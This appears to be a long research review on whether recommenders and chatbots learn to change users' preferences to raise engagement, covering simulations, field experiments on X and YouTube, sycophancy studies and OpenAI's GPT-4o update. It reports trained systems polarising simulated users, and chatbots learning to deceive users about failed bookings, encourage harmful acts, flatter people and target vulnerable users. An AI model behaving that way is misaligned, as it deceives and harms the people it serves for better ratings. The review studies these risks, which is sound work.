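However, companies may reassign users to groups between tests. Users changed by the winning version of an earlier test would then be spread evenly across the new versions, giving none an advantage. A 15-day test could therefore favour a recommender that builds a habit within a week, but not one whose influence takes a year to increase engagement.

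The test must also be precise enough to detect the gain. The 95% confidence interval for the sales increase on 1688 runs from 0.76% to 6.07%, which implies a standard error of about 1.35 percentage points. Suppose two versions are equally good except that one gains an extra 0.1% by influencing its users. If the company kept whichever version did better in a test this noisy, it would keep the influential one about 53% of the time. Kuaishou's retention test was much more sensitive. Cai and colleagues regard a 0.1% increase in daily users as statistically significant, and by the usual standard, a test that sensitive would favour a version with a true 0.1% advantage at least 97% of the time.

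Even a precise test can only select among the versions it is given. Repeated selection cannot increase a recommender's influence on people if all the versions influence them equally, or if the influence disappears when engineers retrain the winner. Population-based training selects unusually strongly because it copies everything a learner has learned, many times during training. A company that runs a few live tests a year and retrains each new design from logs would exert much weaker selection.

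### Why myopia is hard to establish

A recommender trained on a one-step reward can still come from a development process that looks further ahead. Kuaishou's generative recommender learns from the predicted response to one video, but *Multi-Decoder OneRec* also reports how many users return after seven days. If the company rejected new versions that reduced this number, users' behaviour over the following week would affect which version it released. The effective horizon would then be longer than the reward suggests. Carroll and colleagues make this argument about session watch time.

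To establish the horizon, an auditor would need to know what reward the company used and how it selected training examples, tuned settings and decided which versions to release. Even full access to the algorithm might not be enough. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning on the prisoner's dilemma thirty times with identical settings, a discount factor of zero and an artificial starting condition that favoured cooperation. It defected in twenty runs, as a myopic learner should, and mostly cooperated in the other ten. From an ordinary starting point it always defected, so an auditor who had tested it only from there would have concluded that it was myopic.

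## What trained systems do to simulated users

Experiments with simulated users test whether training rewards a learner for changing users and whether the learner acts on that incentive. The experimenter writes the rule by which content changes the users and can read their preferences at every step, which no platform can do with real people. The experiments therefore assume, rather than test, that content changes people and that changed people engage more. Krueger and colleagues ran such tests mainly on learners that an outer loop selected for accuracy, while Kasirzadeh and Evans studied an ordinary reinforcement learner that maximises clicks.

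### Learnable and exploited tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans draw a causal influence diagram that covers several recommendations in a row. Besides the recorded state, the recommendation and the reward, each step has a variable for the preferences that the system doesn't record. The path that worries them is

recommendation → hidden preferences → next recorded state → later reward

An article changes what the user cares about, which affects whether they click on the next one. The system records the click and computes its reward from the record. Designers want recommendations to affect the reward through recorded states alone, without passing through the user's hidden preferences. They can't easily stop those preferences from affecting the record, because a record that didn't depend on what people like would contain nothing to learn from.

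User tampering is "learnable" if the system can raise its expected reward by affecting the user's hidden preferences at some step. This condition is stricter than an instrumental control incentive, which also covers effects that lower that reward.

Kasirzadeh and Evans decide whether a trained system "exploits" user tampering by comparing its policy with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. The system counts as exploiting user tampering if the two policies recommend different things in any state.

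Some behaviour that few people would call tampering also meets this test. In the clickbait example, a system with a long enough horizon shows news only to keep the user's trust, so protecting that trust counts as exploitation. A myopic system can also meet the definition by adapting to users it has changed by accident. Two policies may also differ by chance, as they did when Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning thirty times with identical settings. The order in which a system makes its recommendations is therefore more informative than whether the policies differ.

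### A political feed of thirty posts

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, each episode is 30 recommendations to one user. Every post comes from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and the recommender gets a reward of 1 for each click. The discount factor is 0.999, so late clicks count almost as much as early ones. The five users start with these click probabilities.

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
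|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their probability of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way, and centrists don't react. The probabilities can't rise above 0.75, because the researchers thought it unrealistic for anyone to click on everything from their own side.

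Suppose the factor is always 1.1 (an invented figure) and the system has correctly identified the user as the strong left user. Thirty left-wing posts would bring 12 expected clicks. Seven right-wing posts would bring only 0.7 clicks but would raise the user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts to the cap. Another 23 left-wing posts would then bring 17.25 clicks, for a total of 17.95. A far weaker reaction would still create the incentive. Showing one right-wing post at the start loses 0.3 expected clicks, and the 29 left-wing posts that follow make up for the loss if the factor is above about 1.026.

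The system must learn this from clicks. It records how many posts it has shown from each source and how many of them the user clicked, and these counts can form about 1.9 million states. Kasirzadeh and Evans used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every action in every state and provably converges towards the best policy. A neural network, the usual choice for large recommenders, might have converged on a harmless policy even if tampering produced more reward.

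The researchers then ran the trained policy for 10,000 episodes with each user. With left-wing users it went through three phases:

1. Profile. For roughly the first quarter of the episode, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts, and the clicks revealed the user's leaning.
2. Polarise. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, which these users seldom click.
3. Satisfy. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing posts, which the users now clicked more often.

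Right-wing users got the same pattern with the sides reversed, so the policy wasn't pushing everyone towards one side. The centrist got recommendations that matched their initial preferences. This user serves as a control because the same learner, with the same reward, skipped the polarising phase where it would have had no effect.

The three phases also appeared with four simulated users the policy had not seen in training. Two were more extreme, with a 0.50 probability of clicking on their own side's posts, and two leaned left or right but had little interest in the centre. The policy had therefore learned to respond to patterns of clicks rather than to the five particular users it was trained on.

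### How much the experimenters built in

The obvious objection is that Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed the polarisation themselves. They based the rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation, but they describe it as greatly simplified. The rule also makes the reward for polarising users unusually high, because a polarised user clicks more on their own side's posts and no less on anything else, and the change lasts for the rest of the episode.

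The result depends heavily on how long the change lasts. Suppose half of the increase faded at each step. With a factor of 1.1, showing the strong left user one right-wing post would still lose 0.3 of a click, but it would gain only 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.01 + …, or 0.08 in total. Polarising this user would then reduce total clicks.

The simulation can't show that people react this way, but its result isn't circular, because the reward did not include polarisation and the learner had to forgo clicks for several posts before it gained any. Sparr's *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) instead used rewards designed to encourage learners to shift users' beliefs. Success in that setting would show that a learner can influence users in this way, but not that a reward for clicks leads it to do so.

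A second objection comes from Kasirzadeh and Evans's own test of a crude alternative, which picks sources at random for the first ten posts and then always uses the source with the highest click rate so far. It earned a similar total reward to the learner. They consider this a further reason for concern, because the learner kept converging on the polarising policy over several rounds of retraining even though a safer one did about as well. But the similar totals could equally mean that planned tampering gained very little.

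The crude policy also polarises users. Its ten random posts include about three from the opposing side, which with a factor of 1.1 would raise the strong left user's 0.40 to roughly 0.55. The comparison is therefore between planned and accidental polarisation. For a cleaner test, an experimenter could train the same learner with the polarising effect switched off, then try its policy on users who do polarise. The difference in clicks would show how much the original learner gains by learning to tamper.

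If that difference is small, real systems may not find it. A system that stores a value for every state in a table can detect a slight advantage after enough training. In a real feed, many other things also affect whether people click, so the same advantage would be harder to separate from noise.

### The same recommender with a different psychology

In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) show how much such results depend on the rule for how simulated users' preferences change. They represent preferences and items as lists of numbers, and a user's rating of an item depends on how closely the two lists align. They then model three effects from psychology.

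Mere exposure means that people come to like what they see often. Each recommendation moves the user's preferences a fixed fraction k of the way towards the item:

new preferences = old preferences + k × (item − old preferences)

In operant conditioning, people move towards content that was better than they expected and away from content that was worse. The surprise depends on the current rating minus a weighted average of earlier ones. (The paper's formula has these the other way round, which contradicts its description.)

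Hedonic adaptation means that people return to a baseline after a while, whatever they see:

new preferences = old preferences + k × (baseline − old preferences)

Curmei and colleagues ran each model with a recommender that always picks the item with the highest predicted rating. Under mere exposure, the user's preferences converged on a single item. Under operant conditioning, interest in an item grew until it stopped exceeding expectations, then collapsed to almost nothing before growing in another direction. The researchers know of no such cycles in psychology and say the cycles may reveal a flaw in the model. Under hedonic adaptation alone, preferences returned to the baseline. Recommendations do not affect preferences in that case, so there can be no instrumental control incentive on preferences.

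The three-phase strategy that Kasirzadeh and Evans found is conspicuous because their simulated users react against what they see. If those users followed the mere-exposure model instead, left-wing posts would strengthen a left-wing user's existing taste, so the recommender could show them from the start, without a spell of right-wing posts. The user might end up just as polarised, but the recommendations would look like good matching.

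Curmei and colleagues also built a recommender that deliberately keeps preferences moving by showing only items that lie in the direction its estimate of the user has just shifted. When simulated users had fixed preferences, it did worse than a standard method that usually picks high-rated items but leaves some room for others. When users came to like what they were shown (the mere-exposure effect), it achieved higher ratings and more varied recommendations than the standard method. A company tracking engagement and diversity would see both improve, although the improvement came from changing the users. The recommender did not learn this behaviour through training, but a company that chose among designs by those two measures would favour it.

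The researchers also criticise earlier simulations, some of which predict that interest in a topic grows without limit. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users who adopt preferences they expect to be more rewarding. The researchers criticise this paper more mildly, for not discussing whether this happens with recommenders.

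### Better matching or induced clicks

In *Understanding or Manipulation* (2022, published in a journal in 2024), Zhu, Qin and colleagues try to separate clicks gained by better matching from clicks on things that people didn't want before. Before any recommendations, each simulated user responds to every item separately, and the researchers mark the items with the highest click probabilities as that user's favourites. They then train recommenders, let them interact with the users, and record the click-through rate and the share of clicks that go to favourites. If clicks rise while the favourites' share falls, they call the result manipulation.

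They combine the two measures in a score. The comparison is an "unbiased" ranking, which puts the same items in order of the user's initial preferences. With F for the favourites' share of clicks and C for the click-through rate, the score is

exp( max[(F unbiased − F actual) / (F unbiased + F actual), 0] + max[(C actual − C unbiased) / (C actual + C unbiased), 0] )

Suppose the unbiased ranking has a click-through rate of 0.20 and 60% of its clicks go to favourites. If the tested ranking has a click-through rate of 0.30 and 40% of its clicks go to favourites, each term is 0.2 and the score is about 1.49, where 1 means no manipulation. Because the formula adds the terms, a higher click-through rate alone can push the score above 1. If the favourites' share had stayed at 60%, the score would be about 1.22.

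Zhu and colleagues tested several recommenders in four simulated settings, two with hand-written rules for the users and two with user models learned from data. The recommenders that did better on the usual measures also tended to manipulate users more. Models that consider how the items on a page affect one another got more clicks than models that score each item separately, but a smaller share of those clicks went to users' favourite items. In one case, the model exploited people's tendency to choose an item after seeing similar but worse ones on the same page. When recommendations came one after another, models that used the user's recent behaviour changed users' preferences more.

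Models also tended to be more manipulative when the strategy that produced their training logs was more manipulative. The researchers trained them on mixtures of two logs, one from a strategy that followed users' initial preferences and one from a strategy that only maximised clicks. A platform could therefore pass manipulative behaviour from one model to the next through its logs, even if it never trained any of them to plan ahead.

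Zhu and colleagues count any change in preferences that raises clicks or revenue as manipulation, whatever its cause and whether or not it is good for the user. Someone who discovers jazz through a music service and listens to more of it would count as manipulated. The framework therefore measures profitable influence. That influence may be brief, since the effect of showing worse alternatives on a page may end when the user leaves the page. Platforms can't copy the framework's first step exactly, because they can't ask a real user to respond to every item in the catalogue before recommending anything.

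### Users who form habits

The users in these simulations change by a fixed rule. In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) instead simulate people who learn for themselves. Each chooses between social media and healthier activities by combining habit, based on past rewards, with planning, based on expected consequences. Long sessions bring a later penalty, so a person who acts mostly on habit may keep returning to social media even though it leaves them worse off.

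The recommender is a bandit that gains a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user rejects it. The researchers ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. Few users settled into moderate use. They mostly ended up overusing the service when most of the content was addictive, and gradually left when most of it wasn't.

Here a learner that didn't plan ahead contributed to a lasting change, because the users' own learning made the effect persist. The researchers also added a second module, which gains a point when the user avoids content and loses one when the user stays too long. It reduced overuse, but over time many users left altogether. A version in which both modules learned from every interaction kept more users at a moderate level of use. These categories describe how software agents behaved and aren't clinical diagnoses.

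### Chatbots trained on simulated ratings

Language models can also simulate the users, so the experimenter doesn't have to write a formula for each response. In an early study of this kind, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and built four environments.

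| Environment | Replies per conversation | What earns a good rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage the wish, such as drug use or theft |
| Political questions | 1 | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |
| Booking assistance | 2 | No mention that the booking failed | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
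| Action advice | 2 | A good experience after a harmful act | To leave out risks, so that the user is more likely to act |

In each round of training, the chatbot held conversations, and a language model rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10 as the user would. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on these with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from separate good and bad examples, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, gave similar results.

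The environments test different incentives. In the political questions, and largely in therapy talk, the chatbot scores well by telling people what they already want to hear. In booking assistance, it gets a better rating by creating a false belief in the user. Action advice comes closest to the path Kasirzadeh and Evans describe, because the reply changes what the user does and the result affects later ratings. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic, since the harmful act always turns out well in the short term.

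They call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as those in values. The experiments show that training can reward deception and bad advice within a reply or two, but they don't show a shift in preferences.

In the first experiments, every simulated user gave ratings that the chatbot could exploit. The researchers then changed the users in the therapy-talk setting so that most rated harmful encouragement poorly and a minority rated it well. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice. The users' profiles described the minority as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the chatbot also learned to target them when the profiles left this out.

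The selection method may have given the small group extra weight. Training kept only 6.25% of conversations as positive examples. If all users' conversations were ranked together and the vulnerable 2% of users gave the highest ratings, that group could have supplied up to 32% of those examples. A platform that learned mainly from its highest ratings could have the same problem.

### Safeguards that moved the problem

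Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, they did little to stop the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, though they improved the chatbot's scores on public tests of toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. These tests were poor at detecting the harmful behaviour, since chatbots trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original model.

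The researchers also tried four versions of a filter that used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In booking assistance, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot instead learned to raise doubts about the trip so that the user wouldn't book. In therapy talk and the political questions, the filter removed many of the worst examples, but the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

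When the researchers let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They caution that this reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so it is weak evidence about the model's intentions.

### Real reactions and longer conversations

Later work suggests that a trained system may find a shortcut that has little to do with influencing users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes chatbots trained to earn a predicted "love" reaction, based on users' reactions to earlier messages. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version, which sometimes ended conversations for no reason. People tend to leave a love reaction as they finish a conversation, so saying goodbye raised the predicted score without necessarily making anyone happier.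 It also shortened conversations, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a system learning to keep people engaged.

There is little evidence on longer interactions. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps in exploratory runs and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. Training was unstable at the longer horizons, which they attribute to their training method. We therefore can't tell from these runs whether a longer horizon would strengthen the incentive, or whether a better learner would act on it.

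*PRISM-X* (2026), which compares chatbots' conversations with people and with simulated users, warns that simulated conversations may become less like human ones as they continue. This makes it harder to study slow influence, which would have to appear later in a conversation. With people, the chatbot was more sycophantic than the user, whose own sycophancy rose only gently. Simulated users were highly sycophantic from their first response, became more so, and exceeded the chatbot. The two sides also influenced each other differently. In simulated conversations, more sycophancy from the user predicted slightly less from the chatbot. The tendency to seek a personal relationship spread in both directions between people and chatbots, but simulated users kept it high whatever the chatbot did.

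Better simulators may help, but accuracy on ordinary behaviour isn't enough. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a simulator that predicts how users will engage, including the comments they write. On average it predicted engagement better than a much larger general-purpose model, and it improved as each user's history grew from 10 to 150 interactions. These tests compare its predictions with users' actual responses. A recommender that learned to change people would try sequences that are rare in the logs, such as a long run of posts the user dislikes. The simulator could predict everyday clicks well and still be wrong about how such a sequence affects users.

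## Whether content changes people and whether the change raises engagement

Simulations build in the assumptions that content changes users and that those changes raise engagement, so testing either assumption requires evidence from real people. Each needs separate evidence, because a post can make someone angrier without making them click more, and clicks can rise even when the feed hasn't changed anyone.

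### Mood

Kramer and colleagues published the best-known experiment on mood in 2014. *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* explains that they altered the timelines of a sample of Facebook users so that some saw more positive emotion and others more negative. The results suggested that emotions can spread online without facial expressions or tone of voice. According to *Digital emotional regulation paradox*, the users' later posts changed measurably, and the experiment set off an intense debate about the ethics of emotional manipulation on platforms.

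Posts are an indirect measure of mood. Someone whose friends write about illness may hold back a cheerful message out of tact, not because they feel sadder. The tone of people's posts is also a different outcome from the number they write. A gloomy feed could make someone's posts gloomier without giving the platform any more of them.

*Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn et al., 2014) used the weather to study how emotions spread, without altering anyone's feed. Using data from millions of Facebook users, it showed that rain changed the emotional content of people's status messages and of messages by their friends in other cities where it wasn't raining. Rain in one city is unlikely to directly affect people's moods in another, so the emotion probably passed between the friends. Some of it may have passed by phone rather than through Facebook.

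The weather could also help test the second link, because rain changes people's moods more or less at random and separately from any effect of the post. We could compare how people respond to the same posts on wet and dry days. But rain also keeps people indoors with their phones, so they might use a service more for reasons unrelated to mood. Studying their friends in dry cities would avoid that problem but create another, because the rain changes the posts those friends see as well as their moods.

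### Political attitudes

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed that shows the newest posts first. The engagement-based ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected. When the researchers ranked posts by users' stated preferences instead, angry, partisan and hostile content became less common, but posts that agreed with users' existing views may have become more common.

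These findings are evidence against the defence that engagement ranking gives people what they want, at least on politics. However, they don't show that the ranking changed what anyone wanted. Hostile tweets might get engagement by first making people hostile, or people might find them hard to ignore. The feelings people reported about a tweet may also fade within an hour.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a week-long field experiment on X that tested how posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes affect people. Participants installed a web extension that reordered their feeds as they browsed, either increasing or decreasing their exposure to these posts, which the researchers divided into eight categories. The reordering changed participants' affective polarisation, meaning their hostility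 towards the opposing party.

This is good evidence that the order of posts on a real platform can change the user state. But the researchers chose which posts to move, so the experiment doesn't show that X's own ranking has the same effect. A change over one week also doesn't show that the effect lasts.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment on X's ranking as the company ran it. The researchers paid active users in the United States to keep to one feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Participants got either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. The table gives the results for the roughly one quarter of participants who had been using the chronological feed beforehand. The survey answers come from up to 1,206 people, but the last row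 covers only the 556 whose lists of followed accounts the researchers could collect.

| | Stayed on the chronological feed | Switched to the algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Took a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
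| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current news, switching to the algorithm moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching didn't detectably change which party they supported or how hostile they felt towards the other party. The shift appeared mainly among Republicans and Independents.

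The other participants had started on the algorithmic feed, and switching it off did not move them back. Their combined score changed by 0.02 standard deviations, and the published figures make a shift back of more than about 0.03 unlikely. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led some users to follow conservative activists, whose posts then keep appearing in a chronological feed. After the seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had not switched.

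This explanation is plausible, but the experiment tested it indirectly. No group began on the chronological feed, spent some weeks on the algorithm and then switched back. The researchers inferred persistence by comparing two groups who had initially chosen different feeds, and they acknowledge that the groups may differ in ways they couldn't measure, such as a desire for control. They also relied on most participants to report whether they had kept to the assigned feed, and 85% said they had done so always or most of the time.

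Shorter experiments on video have mostly found no change in attitudes. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that resembled YouTube and recruited 8,883 people in the United States for four experiments. In the first three, each person watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from recommended videos. The recommendations were either balanced, with two videos from each side, or slanted, with three from the side of the video just watched and one from the other. The researchers surveyed people about a week before the session and again right after it. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

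The slanted system changed what people watched but had little effect on their policy attitudes. Liu and colleagues scored these attitudes from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and the experiments could reliably detect differences of 0.02 to 0.04. They found only two effects of the recommendation system on attitudes, both in the third experiment. With slanted rather than balanced recommendations, conservatives ended up 0.03 further to the right, and moderates who began with a conservative video ended up 0.05 further to the right.

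The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory, that recommendations change people by becoming steadily more extreme. Its 1,032 participants watched fixed sequences about the minimum wage, some of which grew more extreme while others stayed at one level. Whether a sequence grew more extreme made no detectable difference. Moderates did respond modestly to whether the whole sequence was liberal or conservative, so the survey could detect an effect.

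### Why the results differ

These results are compatible once we compare how much of the content the experimenters changed, for how long, and what they asked about afterwards.

The sessions lasted 23 minutes, whereas Liu and colleagues note that comparable experiments typically expose people to persuasive material for less than two minutes. But everyone in the first three experiments watched political videos, so the effect being measured is that of the difference between the two recommendation systems. Compared with balanced recommendations, slanted ones changed the liberal share of the videos people chose by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Over four choices, that is about a quarter of a video per liberal and half a video per conservative, so a small difference in attitudes is about what we would expect.

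The field experiments on X changed people's feeds for longer, but duration can't be the whole explanation, because seven weeks of X's algorithm left affective polarisation unchanged while one week of posts reordered by a web extension altered it. The extension specifically targeted hostile political posts, whereas X's algorithm changed many things at once. It raised the share of conservative posts in the feed by only about three percentage points, added entertainment and removed more than half the posts by news organisations.

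Whether small effects add up depends on how quickly they fade. Suppose each session moves someone's attitude by 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, too little for Liu and colleagues to have detected. If nothing faded, thirty sessions would move it by 0.30. If half the accumulated change faded before each new session, the total would never exceed 0.02. We can't determine from a single session which of these is closer to the truth. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Haroon and colleagues followed more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users over time. Nudges led these users to watch more balanced news, but their attitudes didn't detectably change.

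Some outcomes are also easier to change than others. People may have held their party allegiance for decades, but many had probably thought little about a particular criminal investigation before a post about it appeared. In the fourth video experiment, almost 90% of participants said they had learned something new, although making the sequence more extreme had no detectable effect on their policy attitudes. New knowledge also changes the user's state and could affect which videos they open next.

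It also matters whether an experiment turns the algorithm on or off. Gauthier and colleagues discuss a study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in which researchers replaced people's algorithmic feeds with chronological ones and found no detectable effect on their political attitudes. That study tested whether removing the algorithm reverses its effects. If the algorithm had already changed whom people followed, removing it could leave their attitudes where they were. Gauthier and colleagues contrast this with a 2018 experiment in which people who stopped using Facebook became less polarised. People who leave a platform also stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow there.

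### Whether the changed user engages more

Most of these experiments measured both engagement and attitudes, but that doesn't show that one affects the other. Switching to X's algorithmic feed raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and also shifted people's opinions. Engagement may have risen simply because the posts were more appealing. Posts in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, and more of them came from entertainment accounts.

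In other experiments, engagement changed without a detectable change in political attitudes, so recommendations can evidently affect engagement a good deal without first changing people's politics. People given chronological feeds in the 2020 study used Facebook and Instagram less. In the video experiments, slanted recommendations kept moderates who started with a liberal minimum-wage video on the site for 7.3 minutes longer, but moderates who started with a conservative gun-control video watched for 4.9 minutes less.

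These results weaken the argument that platforms gain engagement by making people more partisan. To support that argument, an experimenter would need to show that people whose politics had changed went on to use the service more than they otherwise would have. The results don't rule out engagement gains from other psychological changes, because the surveys mostly measured political attitudes. A person who watches for seven more minutes may be more curious or more irritated than someone who leaves.

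A two-stage trial could test this. The experimenter would randomly assign people to feeds for two months, then randomly reassign them and measure how long they use the service. The figures below, in minutes per day during the second stage, are invented.

| First two months | Then chronological | Then algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 20 | 26 |
| Algorithmic | 22 | 30 |

An ordinary trial keeps each person on one feed, so it would find only the ten-minute difference between 20 and 30. The other two figures show that switching someone to the algorithmic feed adds six of those minutes at once, and having used it for the previous two months adds the other four.

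Those four minutes could still have several causes. The algorithm might have changed people's preferences, people might have followed more accounts, or the system might have learned more about what they already liked. To separate these causes, the experimenter could end the trial by showing everybody the same set of posts, chosen without using anyone's history. If people who had spent two months with the algorithm were still more likely to click, the difference would lie in the people themselves. Companies that already run live tests on randomly chosen users could add these steps.

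### Flattering assistants

Chat assistants offer a simpler test, because a reply can change what someone thinks before they rate it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied replies that take the user's side in a personal dispute. They first collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of them posts where the forum's verdict had gone against the writer. Replies from 11 language models described the writer as not at fault in 51% of these cases on average.

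In one experiment, 804 people read one of four such disputes, imagined that they were the writer, and then read a randomly assigned reply that either supported the writer or agreed with the verdict. In another, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified. Afterwards participants judged their own behaviour and rated the chatbot. The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering version, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

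| | One written reply | Eight-round conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply or replies | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

The effects didn't depend noticeably on people's personality, background or attitude towards AI, so they weren't limited to an unusually suggestible minority. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the version later published in *Science*, brought the total to three experiments and 2,405 participants. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that neither a more neutral tone nor telling people the reply came from an AI changed the results. ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*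 quotes Lee's conclusion that what matters is "what the AI tells you about your actions".

A single exchange can therefore change both the user's judgement and the feedback a company might train on. If a whole conversation counts as one step, an assistant with a one-step horizon would score better by flattering people.

The advantage would not be hard to learn either. The confidence interval for the rating in the longer conversation implies that ratings within each condition varied by about 1.4 points. With that much variation, about 75 rated conversations of each kind would typically separate the two versions by two standard errors. A real assistant would need more data, because only a minority of users give feedback, that feedback is cruder, and the assistant's replies differ in many other ways, but popular assistants have a great many conversations.

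The experiments don't establish that people gave higher ratings because their judgement had changed. They may simply have enjoyed hearing that they were right. Someone who was already certain of that might rate the flattering reply highly without any change in judgement. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change people's view by some means other than the chatbot's reply, as in the two-post example. They could let some participants read the other person's account of the conflict just before giving their ratings. If those participants rated the flattering reply lower, that would suggest that its effect on judgement had been part of its appeal, although the other account might also lower ratings by making the reply look careless.

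The study also had no neutral chatbot. One version told people they were right and the other told them they were wrong, so the gap between them could come largely from criticism lowering people's opinion of themselves. This hardly matters for an instrumental control incentive, which depends on the difference between possible replies, but it leaves unclear whether the flattering chatbot influenced anyone compared with having no assistant.

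*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) shows that another comparison can give a very different answer. The experiment gave 1,500 participants AI advice on decisions in 30 settings, from moral to strategic. The assistant was measurably sycophantic, using flattering language and offering more considerations in favour of what people were already inclined to do. Yet on average its advice moved them away from their initial leanings, contrary to most predictions in a survey of experts. Making the assistant more sycophantic weakened this effect, which suggests that the information in the advice usually outweighed the flattery.

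Both results can hold for the same person. Suppose someone starts at 5 on a 7-point scale of how right they feel. A critical reply might lower them to 3, and a flattering reply that also contains useful points might lower them to 4. The flattering reply would leave them less sure than they were at the start, but surer than the critical reply would. Cheng and colleagues measured the second kind of difference. If people who feel more in the right give higher ratings, training would still reward the assistant for flattering them.

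The two experiments disagree more directly about whether flattery is rewarded, because Schwardmann's participants did not prefer greater sycophancy. The difference may come from what flattery was compared with. In the other experiment, people discussing a painful quarrel had an assistant that either supported or condemned them, and the supportive one understandably got better ratings. Someone asking for help with an ordinary decision may care little whether a useful answer is slightly more or less flattering. If so, how much an assistant gains from flattery depends on the subject and on what it would otherwise have said.

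Cheng and colleagues measured judgements and intentions immediately after the exchange. Someone who felt blameless at the end of the chat might apologise the next morning. The experiments therefore show that people changed their opinion of their own conduct, but not that their preferences changed lastingly. Nor do they show the effect of asking the same assistant about every quarrel for a year.

### The GPT-4o update

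In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that had been trained with user approval as part of its reward. The update made the assistant noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the assistant flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the assistant's standing instructions that Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

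OpenAI trains its assistants partly by reinforcement learning on a combination of reward signals, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

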